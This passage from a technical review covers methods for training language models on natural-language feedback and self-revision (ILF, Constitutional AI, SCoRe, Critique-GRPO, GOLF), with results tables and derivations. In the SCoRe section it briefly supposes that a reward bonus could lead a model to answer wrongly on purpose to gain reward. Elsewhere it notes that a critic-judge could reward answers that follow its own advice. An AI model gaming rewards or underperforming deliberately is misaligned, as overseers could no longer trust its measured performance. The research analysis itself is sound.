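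Human judges then compared each model's summaries with summaries that people had written. The model trained on revisions won 31.3% of the comparisons, against 28.9% for one trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised first drafts. The instruction-tuned model won 22.5% without further training. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. When other judges rated the same summaries in a second round, the revision-trained model's lead over the one trained on human-written summaries shrank to 0.6 points (36.0% against 35.4%). The results suggest only that training on revisions worked about as well as training on human-written summaries.

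Comparisons between pairs of summaries were the stronger signal. In the second round, a reward model trained on these comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries by the instruction-tuned model, and its picks beat human-written summaries 45.1% of the time. When it picked from 64 summaries by the ILF model instead, the win rate rose to 50.8%, level with the human writers.

Feedback accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the model revised a summary without feedback, judges preferred the revision to the first draft 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and selecting the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The instruction-tuned model made the selection by judging whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time. The longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. Since 77% of the feedback was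 about what the summary covered, length may have been a proxy for coverage.

Scheurer and colleagues also tried repeating the cycle, with 100 new pieces of feedback each time. Two cycles beat further training on first-cycle revisions in 53.2% of comparisons. But two and three cycles did about as well as training from scratch on the same number of first-cycle revisions, winning 49.4% and 50.9% of comparisons. Pooling the revisions from three cycles and training from scratch did better (55.6%), so they suspected that the model forgets earlier training when it trains on one small batch after another.

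### Results on short programs

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Their model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, wrote 30 programs per task. For about a third of the tasks, none of the programs passed the tests. People wrote feedback on one failed program for each of these tasks.

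At first the model could hardly use the feedback, and only 2.0% of its revisions passed, though this was more than the 0.4% that passed with feedback from an unrelated task. So Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to revise programs, using 44 repairs by human annotators. This copy's revisions passed 19% of the time, and it produced at least one working program for 61% of another 128 tasks. The final training set had 78 examples, one working revision from each task it solved. The results come from 100 other tasks and are reported as pass@1, the chance that a single program passes, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten does.

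| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs by human annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions guided by human feedback (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Revisions and feedback by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Revisions and feedback by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

The 3-point lead over human repairs could be chance, since there were only 100 tasks. The gap between revisions and the supplied solutions is more interesting because both are correct programs for the same tasks. Chen and colleagues found that the supplied solutions included more programs to which the untrained model assigned very low probability. They suggest that revisions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write on its own.

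The summarisation data only partly fit this explanation. Revisions were more probable than human summaries under the original GPT-3, but training on revisions moved the model further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.55 for human summaries.

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), an extended account of both experiments, says that ILF supplies "an online and on-policy training signal". This is true of the failed programs, which the model generated from the task alone. But the revisions came from a separately trained copy that was given the feedback, so they were off-policy for the prompt on which the final model trained.

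InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, was a poor critic. Training on its revisions made the model slightly worse. In 14% of a sample of 50 comments, InstructGPT said nothing needed fixing, although every program had failed its tests. Another 8% of the comments were irrelevant. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved, and most later methods do use a model as the critic. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paired the revision with only the question, as ILF did, but used online reinforcement learning, where failed answers also affect training.

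### Constitutional AI: revisions first, reinforcement later

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already used the model itself as the critic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with an assistant that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse, and gave it prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful answers. For example, it recommended an app when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

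The model then received a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It next received an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and in the new version it advised against the idea. The model went through four such rounds per prompt, each starting from the latest revision. Each round used instructions drawn at random from 16 written principles, together called the "constitution".

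Bai and colleagues then dropped the critiques and paired each revision with the original prompt. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on revisions from all four rounds, for about 183,000 prompts, and mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful assistant to keep the new model useful. This is one cycle of ILF, except that the critiques come from a different source and there is no step that selects the best revision.

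Reinforcement learning followed, using new answers instead of the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chose the better one according to a principle from a second list. A preference model learned to predict these choices, along with human choices about helpfulness, and its score served as the reward. In this final stage, the current policy wrote every answer from the conversation alone, so the policy gradient included no revisions and needed no importance weight.

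The revisions still mattered, because they determined the policy that reinforcement learning started from. A policy that always complies with harmful requests never samples a good refusal, so reinforcement learning has none to reward. Fine-tuning on revisions makes good refusals common enough for the policy to sample them itself, which makes them on-policy. Bai and colleagues justify the first stage in much the same way, saying that it reduces the need for exploration.

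Bai and colleagues scored the answers from each round of revision with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. A combined score for both qualities also rose. The fall in helpfulness is partly due to the test, since all the prompts were attempts to elicit harm and refusing such a request is less helpful to the user. Bai and colleagues also warn that the scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious.

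Critiques seem to have helped large models surprisingly little. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models produced more harmful text than with a critique, but the difference was barely noticeable for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally still an improvement. An instruction to remove harmful content already contains most of the information a critique would provide. Critiques matter more on hard maths problems, where Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step critiques helped models correct many more answers than a bare verdict of "incorrect" did.

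In conversations with crowdworkers, the model that had only been fine-tuned was more harmless than the helpful assistant but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for harm. It was also less helpful than either. After the reinforcement learning stage, it was more harmless than both.

### Why imitation did not teach self-correction

Tayal and colleagues trace Self-Refine's loop of self-critique and revision back to Constitutional AI, and note that such loops degrade when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied a particularly hard version of this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their revision prompt contains the question, the first attempt and a fixed sentence saying that there might be an error. It does not indicate whether or where there is one, so the model has to act as its own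 critic.

Without training in self-correction, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 52.6% accuracy on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second, measured on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. It corrected 23 wrong answers but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning a model on its own corrections. One method, STaR, trains only on two-attempt transcripts in which the model corrects a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, builds artificial transcripts by placing a correct answer after a wrong answer to the same problem. They also tried each method with extra transcripts in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone. The last two columns of the table give shares of all 500 problems.

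| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine (prompting only) | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
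| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning failed in two ways. First, the models almost stopped editing their answers. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. In the most extreme case, the last version of Pair-SFT, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. When the two attempts in the training transcripts are similar, a model can safely imitate them by copying its first attempt, which requires no understanding of errors.

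The second failure was a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model later made. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, including ones for problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in a coding test, Pair-SFT raised the success rate at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, but the trained model's accuracy dropped by 1.8 points when it tried to correct its own programs.

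This mismatch differs from the one in ILF, where training pairs an answer with a different prompt from the one that produced it. Here the prompt format stays the same, but the first attempts inside the prompts come from an outdated model. Weighting the revision by its own probability ratio would not help, because the shift is in the distribution of prompts.

### SCoRe's two stages

On-policy reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because it samples both attempts from the current model, but the model can still stop making edits. Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt and expected the gap between the attempts to widen. Instead, both attempts improved together, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model earns as much reward for repeating a correct first answer as for correcting a wrong one.

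SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, pushes the model away from the first of these solutions in two stages. Stage I rewards the second attempt $y_1$ and penalises any change in how the model writes the first attempt $y_0$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y_1)\right] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_0)\big).$$

The reference policy is the original model, and $\beta_2$ is large. Since the first attempts can hardly improve, the model can earn more only by revising better. Stage II removes the strict penalty and rewards both attempts, with a bonus for progress on the second:

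$$R(y_1) + \alpha\,\big(R(y_1) - R(y_0)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and $-2$ for changing a right one to a wrong one. A mild KL penalty applies to both attempts throughout.

If a model were credited with the total reward for both attempts, the bonus could teach it to get the first one wrong on purpose, because a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 while two right attempts earn 2. The MATH results show no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

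### What SCoRe achieved

SCoRe reached 64.4% on the second attempt, 4.4 points above its first and the largest gain in the comparison. The untrained model lost 11.2 points between attempts, so the difference is 15.6 points. Most of this difference comes from the model spoiling fewer right answers. As a share of all 500 problems, spoiled answers fell by 14.4 points, while repaired answers rose by only 1.2. The 1.2-point rise understates the improvement in repair, because a better first attempt leaves fewer errors to fix. As a share of wrong first attempts, repairs rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

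For code, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

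Here the model did learn to repair its errors. It fixed about twice as many programs as before training, and its gain on the second attempt grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 12.2 points is 20 programs.

Further runs on MATH tested parts of the method. Removing Stage I reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in Stage II also reduced the gain to 2.2, and lowered first-attempt accuracy by about 4 points. Each drop in the gain was around 2 points, or about ten problems, so the relative importance of the parts is uncertain, though every change reduced the gain.

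Self-correction also made better use of computing time than independent attempts alone. With 32 answers per problem, taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the answers for first attempts and half for corrections raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, and they needed an answer checker during training but not afterwards.

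SCoRe avoids the mismatch between prompts because every revision stays with the prompt that produced it, but it optimises how well the model corrects itself on a second try. For a user who sees only the first answer, it would be ideal for the model to answer correctly at once and make no edits afterwards, which is the behaviour Kumar and colleagues set out to prevent. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning gave a slightly better first attempt on MATH than SCoRe did, 61.8% against 60.0%, though accuracy then fell by 2.4 points when the model tried to correct itself. Later two-turn methods kept the on-policy second turn and replaced the fixed sentence with an informative critique, but Song and colleagues still found little transfer to first answers on most of their tasks.

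## Critique-GRPO and GOLF: adding revisions to the sampled group

Unlike SCoRe, the later methods Critique-GRPO and GOLF pair a revision with the question alone. They add the revision to the group of first answers so that a group can still provide a training signal when every first answer fails.

### How Critique-GRPO builds a group

In Critique-GRPO (Zhang et al.), the model first samples seven answers to a question. A program checks each final answer against the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A critic, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments, critiques each answer. If its verdict disagrees with the program's, it has to rewrite the critique.

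If any of the seven answers is right, training continues as in ordinary GRPO. If all seven are wrong, the model revises each of them, with the question, the failed answer and its critique in the prompt. The trainer keeps one of the seven revisions, a correct one if possible and otherwise a random one. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the all-failed condition and has the model revise every answer.)

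The revision joins the seven failures in a group of eight, and the mean reward of all eight is the baseline. With one correct revision the mean is 1/8, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.125 and the revision gets 0.875. If no revision is correct, all eight rewards are zero and the model still learns nothing from the group. Zhang and colleagues say their method also penalises failed revisions, but under these settings a failed revision is always in a group whose rewards are all zero, so its advantage is zero.

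The objective averages over the failures and the revisions separately, so the single off-policy revision carries a weight of 0.875 in the update, while the seven failures together carry 0.125.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which would pull the policy back towards the original model while the revision pulls it away. Cao and colleagues proved that an update without importance weights can leave the best policy unchanged under only one condition, and removing the penalty gives up that condition.

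Zhang and colleagues chose the seven-to-one mix after trying ratios of first answers to revisions from 1:1 to 7:1. When revisions made up a larger share, the policy's entropy (a measure of how random its output is) jumped late in training and performance fell. They attribute this to the distribution shift that the revisions introduce.

### The shaping function from LUFFY

Each token of the revision also needs a weight in the update. Zhang and colleagues took their weighting from LUFFY, a method for learning from a stronger model's solutions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. They grouped one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with seven answers from the model being trained.

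The importance weight of a token in that solution is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1 because the two models tokenize text differently and because this let them use existing collections of solutions. The weight is then $p$, the trained model's probability for the token given the question and the preceding text.

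The gradient of $p$ is $p\,\nabla \log p$, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of the push it would get in supervised fine-tuning. In practice the model reinforced the tokens it already found likely and neglected the others. Its accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about what on-policy training reached. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ with a shaping function:

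$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

Differentiating it, and using $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ again, gives

$$\nabla f(p) = \frac{\gamma}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla p = \frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla \log p.$$

The fraction in front of $\nabla \log p$ scales the token's update. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\gamma(\gamma-p)/(p+\gamma)^3$, which is positive below $p=\gamma$ and negative above it. The fraction is therefore largest at $p=\gamma$, where it equals 1/4.

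| Token probability $p$ | Supervised fine-tuning | LUFFY without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Shaping gives unfamiliar tokens more weight, relative to familiar ones, than using $p$ itself would. It gives very rare tokens much less weight than supervised fine-tuning does, with almost no update at a probability of one in a thousand. It mostly strengthens tokens to which the model already assigns an appreciable probability. In Critique-GRPO, a revision token with a probability of 0.1 counts about twelve times as much as a token in one of the failures.

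$\gamma$ is chosen by experiment. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which runs LUFFY as a comparison method, used 0.1 after also trying 0.01 and 0.2. Trained using LUFFY with shaping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5 after on-policy training on the same questions.

Shaping does not recover the on-policy gradient. A token-level importance weight would be $p/q$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the revision prompt, but the shaped factor does not depend on $q$. Suppose two tokens both have a probability of 0.1 given the question alone, and the critique leaves the first at 0.1 but raises the second to 1. Their importance weights are 1 and 0.1, but shaping multiplies both by 0.25. Even if the critique had no effect and the revision were on-policy, shaping would distort the update, because the correct weight would be 1 for every token while the shaped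 factor would still depend on $p$.

Yan and colleagues left out the denominator for practical reasons that don't apply to Critique-GRPO, where the same model writes the revision and the trainer can record $q$ while sampling.

In the earlier counting example, the exact gradient pushes answer B, which uses the ordinary method ($p = 0.09$), nine times as hard as answer C, which uses the critic's hint ($p = 0.01$). If each answer is treated as a single token, weighting by $p$ pushes B 5.4 times as hard as C on average, shaping 1.8 times, and plain imitation 0.6 times. Shaping therefore falls between imitation and a real correction, and it leaves much of the critic's bias toward C in place.

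### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 maths problems. They tested it on five maths benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, and reported the best checkpoint of each reinforcement learning run. Two of the maths benchmarks, AMC23 with 40 questions and AIME24 with 30, are very small and come from American competitions. The last two columns of the table regroup the published scores to separate these two from the six larger benchmarks, which each have about 200 questions or more.

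| Training | Average of all eight | Average of the six larger | Correct on AMC23 and AIME24, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 34.7 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on correct revisions | 35.21 | 36.8 | 23 |
| GRPO | 41.18 | 45.0 | 22 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 42.66 | 48.0 | 20 |
| The same, plus a randomly chosen revision | 43.26 | 46.7 | 25 |
| The same, preferring correct revisions | 43.95 | 48.3 | 23 |
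| The same, with shaping (full method) | 47.08 | 49.0 | 31 |
| GRPO first, then fine-tuning on revisions | 43.15 | 46.3 | 25 |

The full method beat fine-tuning on revisions by 11.9 points. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of that gain, since GRPO without the KL penalty beat fine-tuning by 7.5 points without using revisions. The revisions and their special treatment added the other 4.4 points, 3.1 of which came with the shaping function.

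However, the 4.4 points come mostly from the two small benchmarks. The full method correctly answered 11 more of their 70 competition questions than GRPO without the KL penalty, which accounts for 83% of the gain in the average. On the six larger benchmarks, the average gain was 1.0 point, with slight drops on MATH-500 and on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Removing the KL penalty had raised the average on those six by 3.0 points.

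The jump on AMC23 is probably not a fluke of a single run. Zhang and colleagues tried different critics, critique types and partial versions of Critique-GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and all but one run solved 21 to 25 of the 40 questions, compared with 16 for GRPO without the KL penalty. But every run was tested on the same 40 questions and scored with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Yan and colleagues averaged 32 sampled answers per question on AMC and AIME because those sets are small.

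Results with other models were more favourable. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all eight scores were 3 to 8 points higher than with GRPO. With Qwen3-32B, the overall average rose from 73.68 to 77.60, and the average across the six larger benchmarks rose by 3.1 points. Both comparisons were with ordinary GRPO, so part of the gain may come from dropping the KL penalty.

The last row of the table reports a sequential version, which tests whether revisions need to be part of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO to convergence, had the model revise its remaining failures, and then fine-tuned it on the correct revisions. This version scored 3.9 points less than the full method. The comparison is unfair to the sequential version because its first stage scored 41.18, the same as GRPO with the KL penalty. On the six larger benchmarks, GRPO without that penalty scored 48.0, while the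 sequential version scored 46.3. A fairer test would fine-tune on revisions after GRPO without the penalty.

### How much the critique has to contain

Zhang and colleagues ran the full method with each of the three critique types they had tested on persistent failures, and with a much longer version of the step-by-step type.

| Critique | Typical length | Average of all eight | Average of the six larger | Correct on AMC23 and AIME24, out of 70 |
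|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 7 tokens | 44.62 | 48.1 | 26 |
| Verdict and correct answer | 15 tokens | 45.30 | 48.3 | 28 |
| Step by step | 683 tokens | 47.08 | 49.0 | 31 |
| Step by step, very detailed | 2,079 tokens | 46.00 | 48.1 | 30 |

A bare verdict appears to provide almost half of the full method's gain over GRPO without the KL penalty, but nearly all of that advantage comes from six extra questions on AMC23. On the larger benchmarks, the bare verdict gained 0.1 points, which is more consistent with the earlier test, where bare verdicts rarely led to correct revisions.

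The order of the first three types matches a search argument by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options at each. A learner told only that an attempt is incorrect may have to try up to $S^L$ solutions. If the critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, which takes at most about $LS$ tries. With five steps and ten options at each, that is 50 tries instead of 100,000. This explains why a detailed critique makes a correct revision easier to find, but not whether the model can then produce the solution without the critique.

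When Zhang and colleagues made the critiques misleading by swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions, the policy's entropy rose sharply and performance fell. Extra text in the prompt is evidently not enough to produce the gains.

### Does a stronger critic explain the gain?

GPT-4o is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and its critiques can contain much more than a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues print one, about a sphere inside a cone, that outlines the correct approach and gives the final answer, 7/25. A revision based on such a critique may be partly GPT-4o's solution reworded by Qwen, in which case the training would amount to copying a stronger model.

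Two results count against this as the main explanation. The first is that DeepCritic-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters that was trained specifically to write critiques, gave a higher average (47.98) than GPT-4o (47.08) or the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (46.79). DeepCritic also led on the six larger benchmarks, where it averaged 50.1.

In the second, Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers and scored 68.13, compared with 63.75 for GRPO and 68.26 with GPT-4o as the critic. GPT-4o's critiques therefore gave this model almost no advantage over its own. Qwen3-8B saw the reference answers while writing its critiques. When it had no reference answers and also judged its own answers, it scored 66.09, still above GRPO, which used the reference answers for its rewards. Compared with GRPO without the KL penalty, which scored 64.46, the gains with and without reference answers shrink to 3.7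 and 1.6 points.

The small benchmarks inflate these figures too. On the six larger ones, self-critique beat GRPO without the KL penalty by 1.7 points with reference answers and by 1.3 without them. Qwen3-8B therefore improves without a stronger critic, but only modestly. The result may not extend to weaker models, which could be much worse at finding their own errors.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on revisions written by a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which saw critiques that included the correct final answer. Qwen3-8B scored 65.55, compared with 66.29 when it wrote its own revisions with the same type of critique. Entropy was higher than with self-critique, but accuracy was lower. They suspect that the weaker model's text was both further from the policy and of poorer quality.

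### GOLF: one revision from several failures

Critique-GRPO revises each failed answer separately. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues for revising them together, because one attempt may get right a step that another gets wrong. Its method, GOLF, puts all the failed answers and their critiques into a single revision prompt, from which the model samples eight revisions.

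They first tested this idea without training, on 500 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all four attempts. When the model was told only that its solution was wrong, none of its revisions succeeded. With other failed attempts in the prompt, 6.65% succeeded, and with a critique by a much larger model, 17.00% did. Combining the two raised this only slightly, to 17.55%, but the share of problems with at least one success in four revisions rose somewhat more, from 27.6% with critiques alone to 30.4%.

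The prompts tell the model to give only the new answer and, for maths, to avoid referring to the earlier attempts or the feedback, so that the revision reads like a reply to the question alone.

When a group's average reward is below 1/8, GOLF replaces a random failure with a randomly chosen correct revision, if there is one. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, an average below 1/8 means every answer failed. The group stays at eight, and the advantages are again 0.875 for the revision and −0.125 for each failure. GOLF divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of averaging failures and revisions separately, so before shaping, a revision of average length carries as much weight as the seven failures together.

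Unlike Critique-GRPO, GOLF includes the revision prompt in its weight. For each token it computes

$$u = \frac{p}{q} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the model that sampled the revision and $x_1$ contains the question, the failures and their critiques. This is the token-level importance weight. GOLF then passes it through the same shaping function, again with a constant of 0.1, so the gradient factor becomes $\gamma u/(u+\gamma)^2$. It peaks at $u = 0.1$, where the revision prompt has made a token ten times as likely.

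| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Importance weight | Critique-GRPO factor | GOLF factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Unusual, but unaffected by the critique | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Certain once the critique is in view | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Answer C in the counting example | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.139 |

If the revision prompt did not change any token's probability, GOLF would give every token a factor of 0.083, and the update on the revision would be the ordinary policy gradient at a twelfth of its strength. Critique-GRPO does not have this property. For tokens that the critique makes more likely, by up to ten times, the GOLF factor rises as the importance weight falls, so GOLF emphasises tokens that importance weighting would play down. This is reasonable if the model is learning the task from the critique, but not if it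 is only picking up a habit.

GOLF also trains the model to revise. The eight revisions form a second group with its own baseline, and GRPO trains on them under the revision prompt, where they are on-policy. This should improve the revisions that are added to the first group. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because both tasks share the same weights and some of the improvement in first answers could come from learning to revise.

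### Results on open-ended tasks

Huang and colleagues applied GOLF to ordinary chat requests, which have no reference answer that a program could check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 7,500 requests. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, compared each answer with one by GPT-4o and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the trained model's answer better. It also wrote the critique in the same output, under instructions not to mention or copy from the GPT-4o answer. Because the same model wrote the critiques and assigned the rewards, it could reward answers for following its own advice. GPT-4o did the final evaluation, though the appendix lists GPT-4.1 for two of the benchmarks.

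The runs in the GRPO columns below used the same judge and the same comparison with GPT-4o's answers, but no revisions. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the other scores range from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Llama: GRPO | Llama: Critique-GRPO | Llama: GOLF | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: Critique-GRPO | Qwen: GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 45.47 | 47.45 | 53.42 | 66.34 | 68.20 | 71.80 |
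| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.19 | 43.31 | 69.67 (doubtful) | 68.34 | 69.82 | 71.94 |
| WildBench | 25.54 | 25.09 | 34.42 | 67.77 | 64.84 | 68.16 |
| Arena-Hard 1 | 49.20 | 50.15 | 52.40 | 81.20 | 81.95 | 80.90 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 13.30 | 13.73 | 25.03 | 50.10 | 49.63 | 52.00 |
| Creative Writing 3 | 62.95 | 65.76 | 66.21 | 68.08 | 67.30 | 70.78 |

Huang and colleagues report an average of 50.19 for GOLF on Llama, 9.3 points above Critique-GRPO. That average includes a score of 69.67 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which corrects for judges' liking for long answers. The score is probably a mistake. The axis labels on their own training curve for this benchmark stop at 50, and their text puts the gain over the GRPO score of 43.19 at 12.7%, which would mean about 48.7. The average would then be 46.7. (Their percentages for two other benchmarks do not match the table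 either, so 48.7 is only a rough estimate.)

Without the doubtful benchmark, the Llama averages over the other five scores are 39.3 for GRPO, 40.4 for Critique-GRPO and 46.3 for GOLF. GOLF still leads Critique-GRPO by about 6 points, and much of that lead comes from Arena-Hard 2 and WildBench. On Qwen, the published averages are 66.97, 66.96 and 69.26 in the same order, so GOLF leads by 2.3 points. The final evaluation is not fully independent of the training signal, because the reward came from comparisons with GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o also judged the results.

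GOLF samples twice as many texts per request as the GRPO runs in the table. When Huang and colleagues ran GRPO with 16 sampled answers per request, its average on the four other benchmarks with published figures rose from 37.7 to 39.7, still below GOLF's 44.5. So extra sampling explains only a small part of GOLF's lead.

The doubtful score also affects the tests of GOLF's parts, which use the same Llama model. If that score is excluded, removing the critiques lowers performance on the three remaining benchmarks by 6.1 points and removing the other failed attempts lowers it by 2.3, which agrees with the earlier test on maths problems. But if GOLF's true length-controlled score is near 48.7, both reduced versions scored higher than the full one on that benchmark, with 51.0 and 52.7.

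### Maths again, with another team's Critique-GRPO

Huang and colleagues also trained on 4,000 maths problems, using critiques that gave only the verdict and the correct answer. They averaged scores over eight sampled answers per question, which is less noisy than scoring a single greedy answer.

| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.05 | 38.02 | 78.61 |
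| Critique-GRPO | 55.49 | 37.86 | 77.58 |
| GOLF | 58.49 | 41.65 | 80.74 |

In these runs Critique-GRPO was no better than GRPO. On the smaller Qwen3-4B it gained about 1 point on average, almost entirely from AIME24. This fits the suspicion that much of the original gain on competition questions does not generalise. The weaker results could also be because researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, or because Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. GOLF gained about 3 points over GRPO on both models.

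GOLF also improved Qwen3-8B's instruction following, raising its IFEval score from 84.76 to 87.80. On programming problems, where failed tests and error messages served as the critique, GOLF scored 47.71, compared with 44.08 for GRPO.

### When to add a revision

Huang and colleagues compared GOLF's trigger with a version that always inserts the highest-reward revision, whether or not the model's own answers have failed. On the four Llama benchmarks without the doubtful score, this version averaged 34.8, below the 37.7 of GRPO without revisions. Fine-tuning on the revisions instead of adding them to the group averaged 35.4, also below plain GRPO. These comparisons support the trigger's premise that off-policy text helps when the group has no signal of its own but may interfere when it does.

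*More Than a Score* describes VerRec, a later variant that has no trigger and still improves. It trains a language model to recommend the next product to a shopper, with each recommendation written as a short code that stands for one product. A second model plays the shopper and reviews the recommendation, and the first model then revises it. VerRec revises all eight candidates and trains on all sixteen originals and revisions, with the same shaping function as Critique-GRPO and a small KL penalty. Failed revisions can get negative advantages, but the shaped factor vanishes as $p$ approaches zero, so the update does not keep lowering the probability of text that the model has almost stopped writing.

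Recommendations improved steadily as the number of revised candidates rose from zero to eight. On phone accessories, the correct product was among the top ten suggestions 5.25% of the time, compared with 4.77% for the same starting model after reinforcement learning without feedback. Training took 1.47 times as long. The contrast with GOLF may be due to length, since the two prompts can diverge much less over a code of a few tokens than over a chat answer of several hundred.

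The VerRec experiments also test whether the content of the feedback matters, beyond the chance to make a second attempt. Feedback limited to "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as no feedback, and feedback written for a different shopper about the same product worked worse than none. The main reward depends on whether the suggestion matches the next product in the shopper's real history, so pleasing the simulated shopper does not by itself increase that reward.

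## RL from Text Feedback: testing importance weights on revisions

Critique-GRPO and GOLF both took their shaping function from LUFFY. In February 2026, Song and colleagues trained the same model with several different weights to test what weight a revision should get. In their setting, RL from Text Feedback (RLTF), critiques are available only during training, so success means a better first answer when the model is given only the question.

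They propose two methods. RLTF-SD, for self-distillation, trains the first-turn policy on revisions. RLTF-FM, for feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique.

### One objective, several weights

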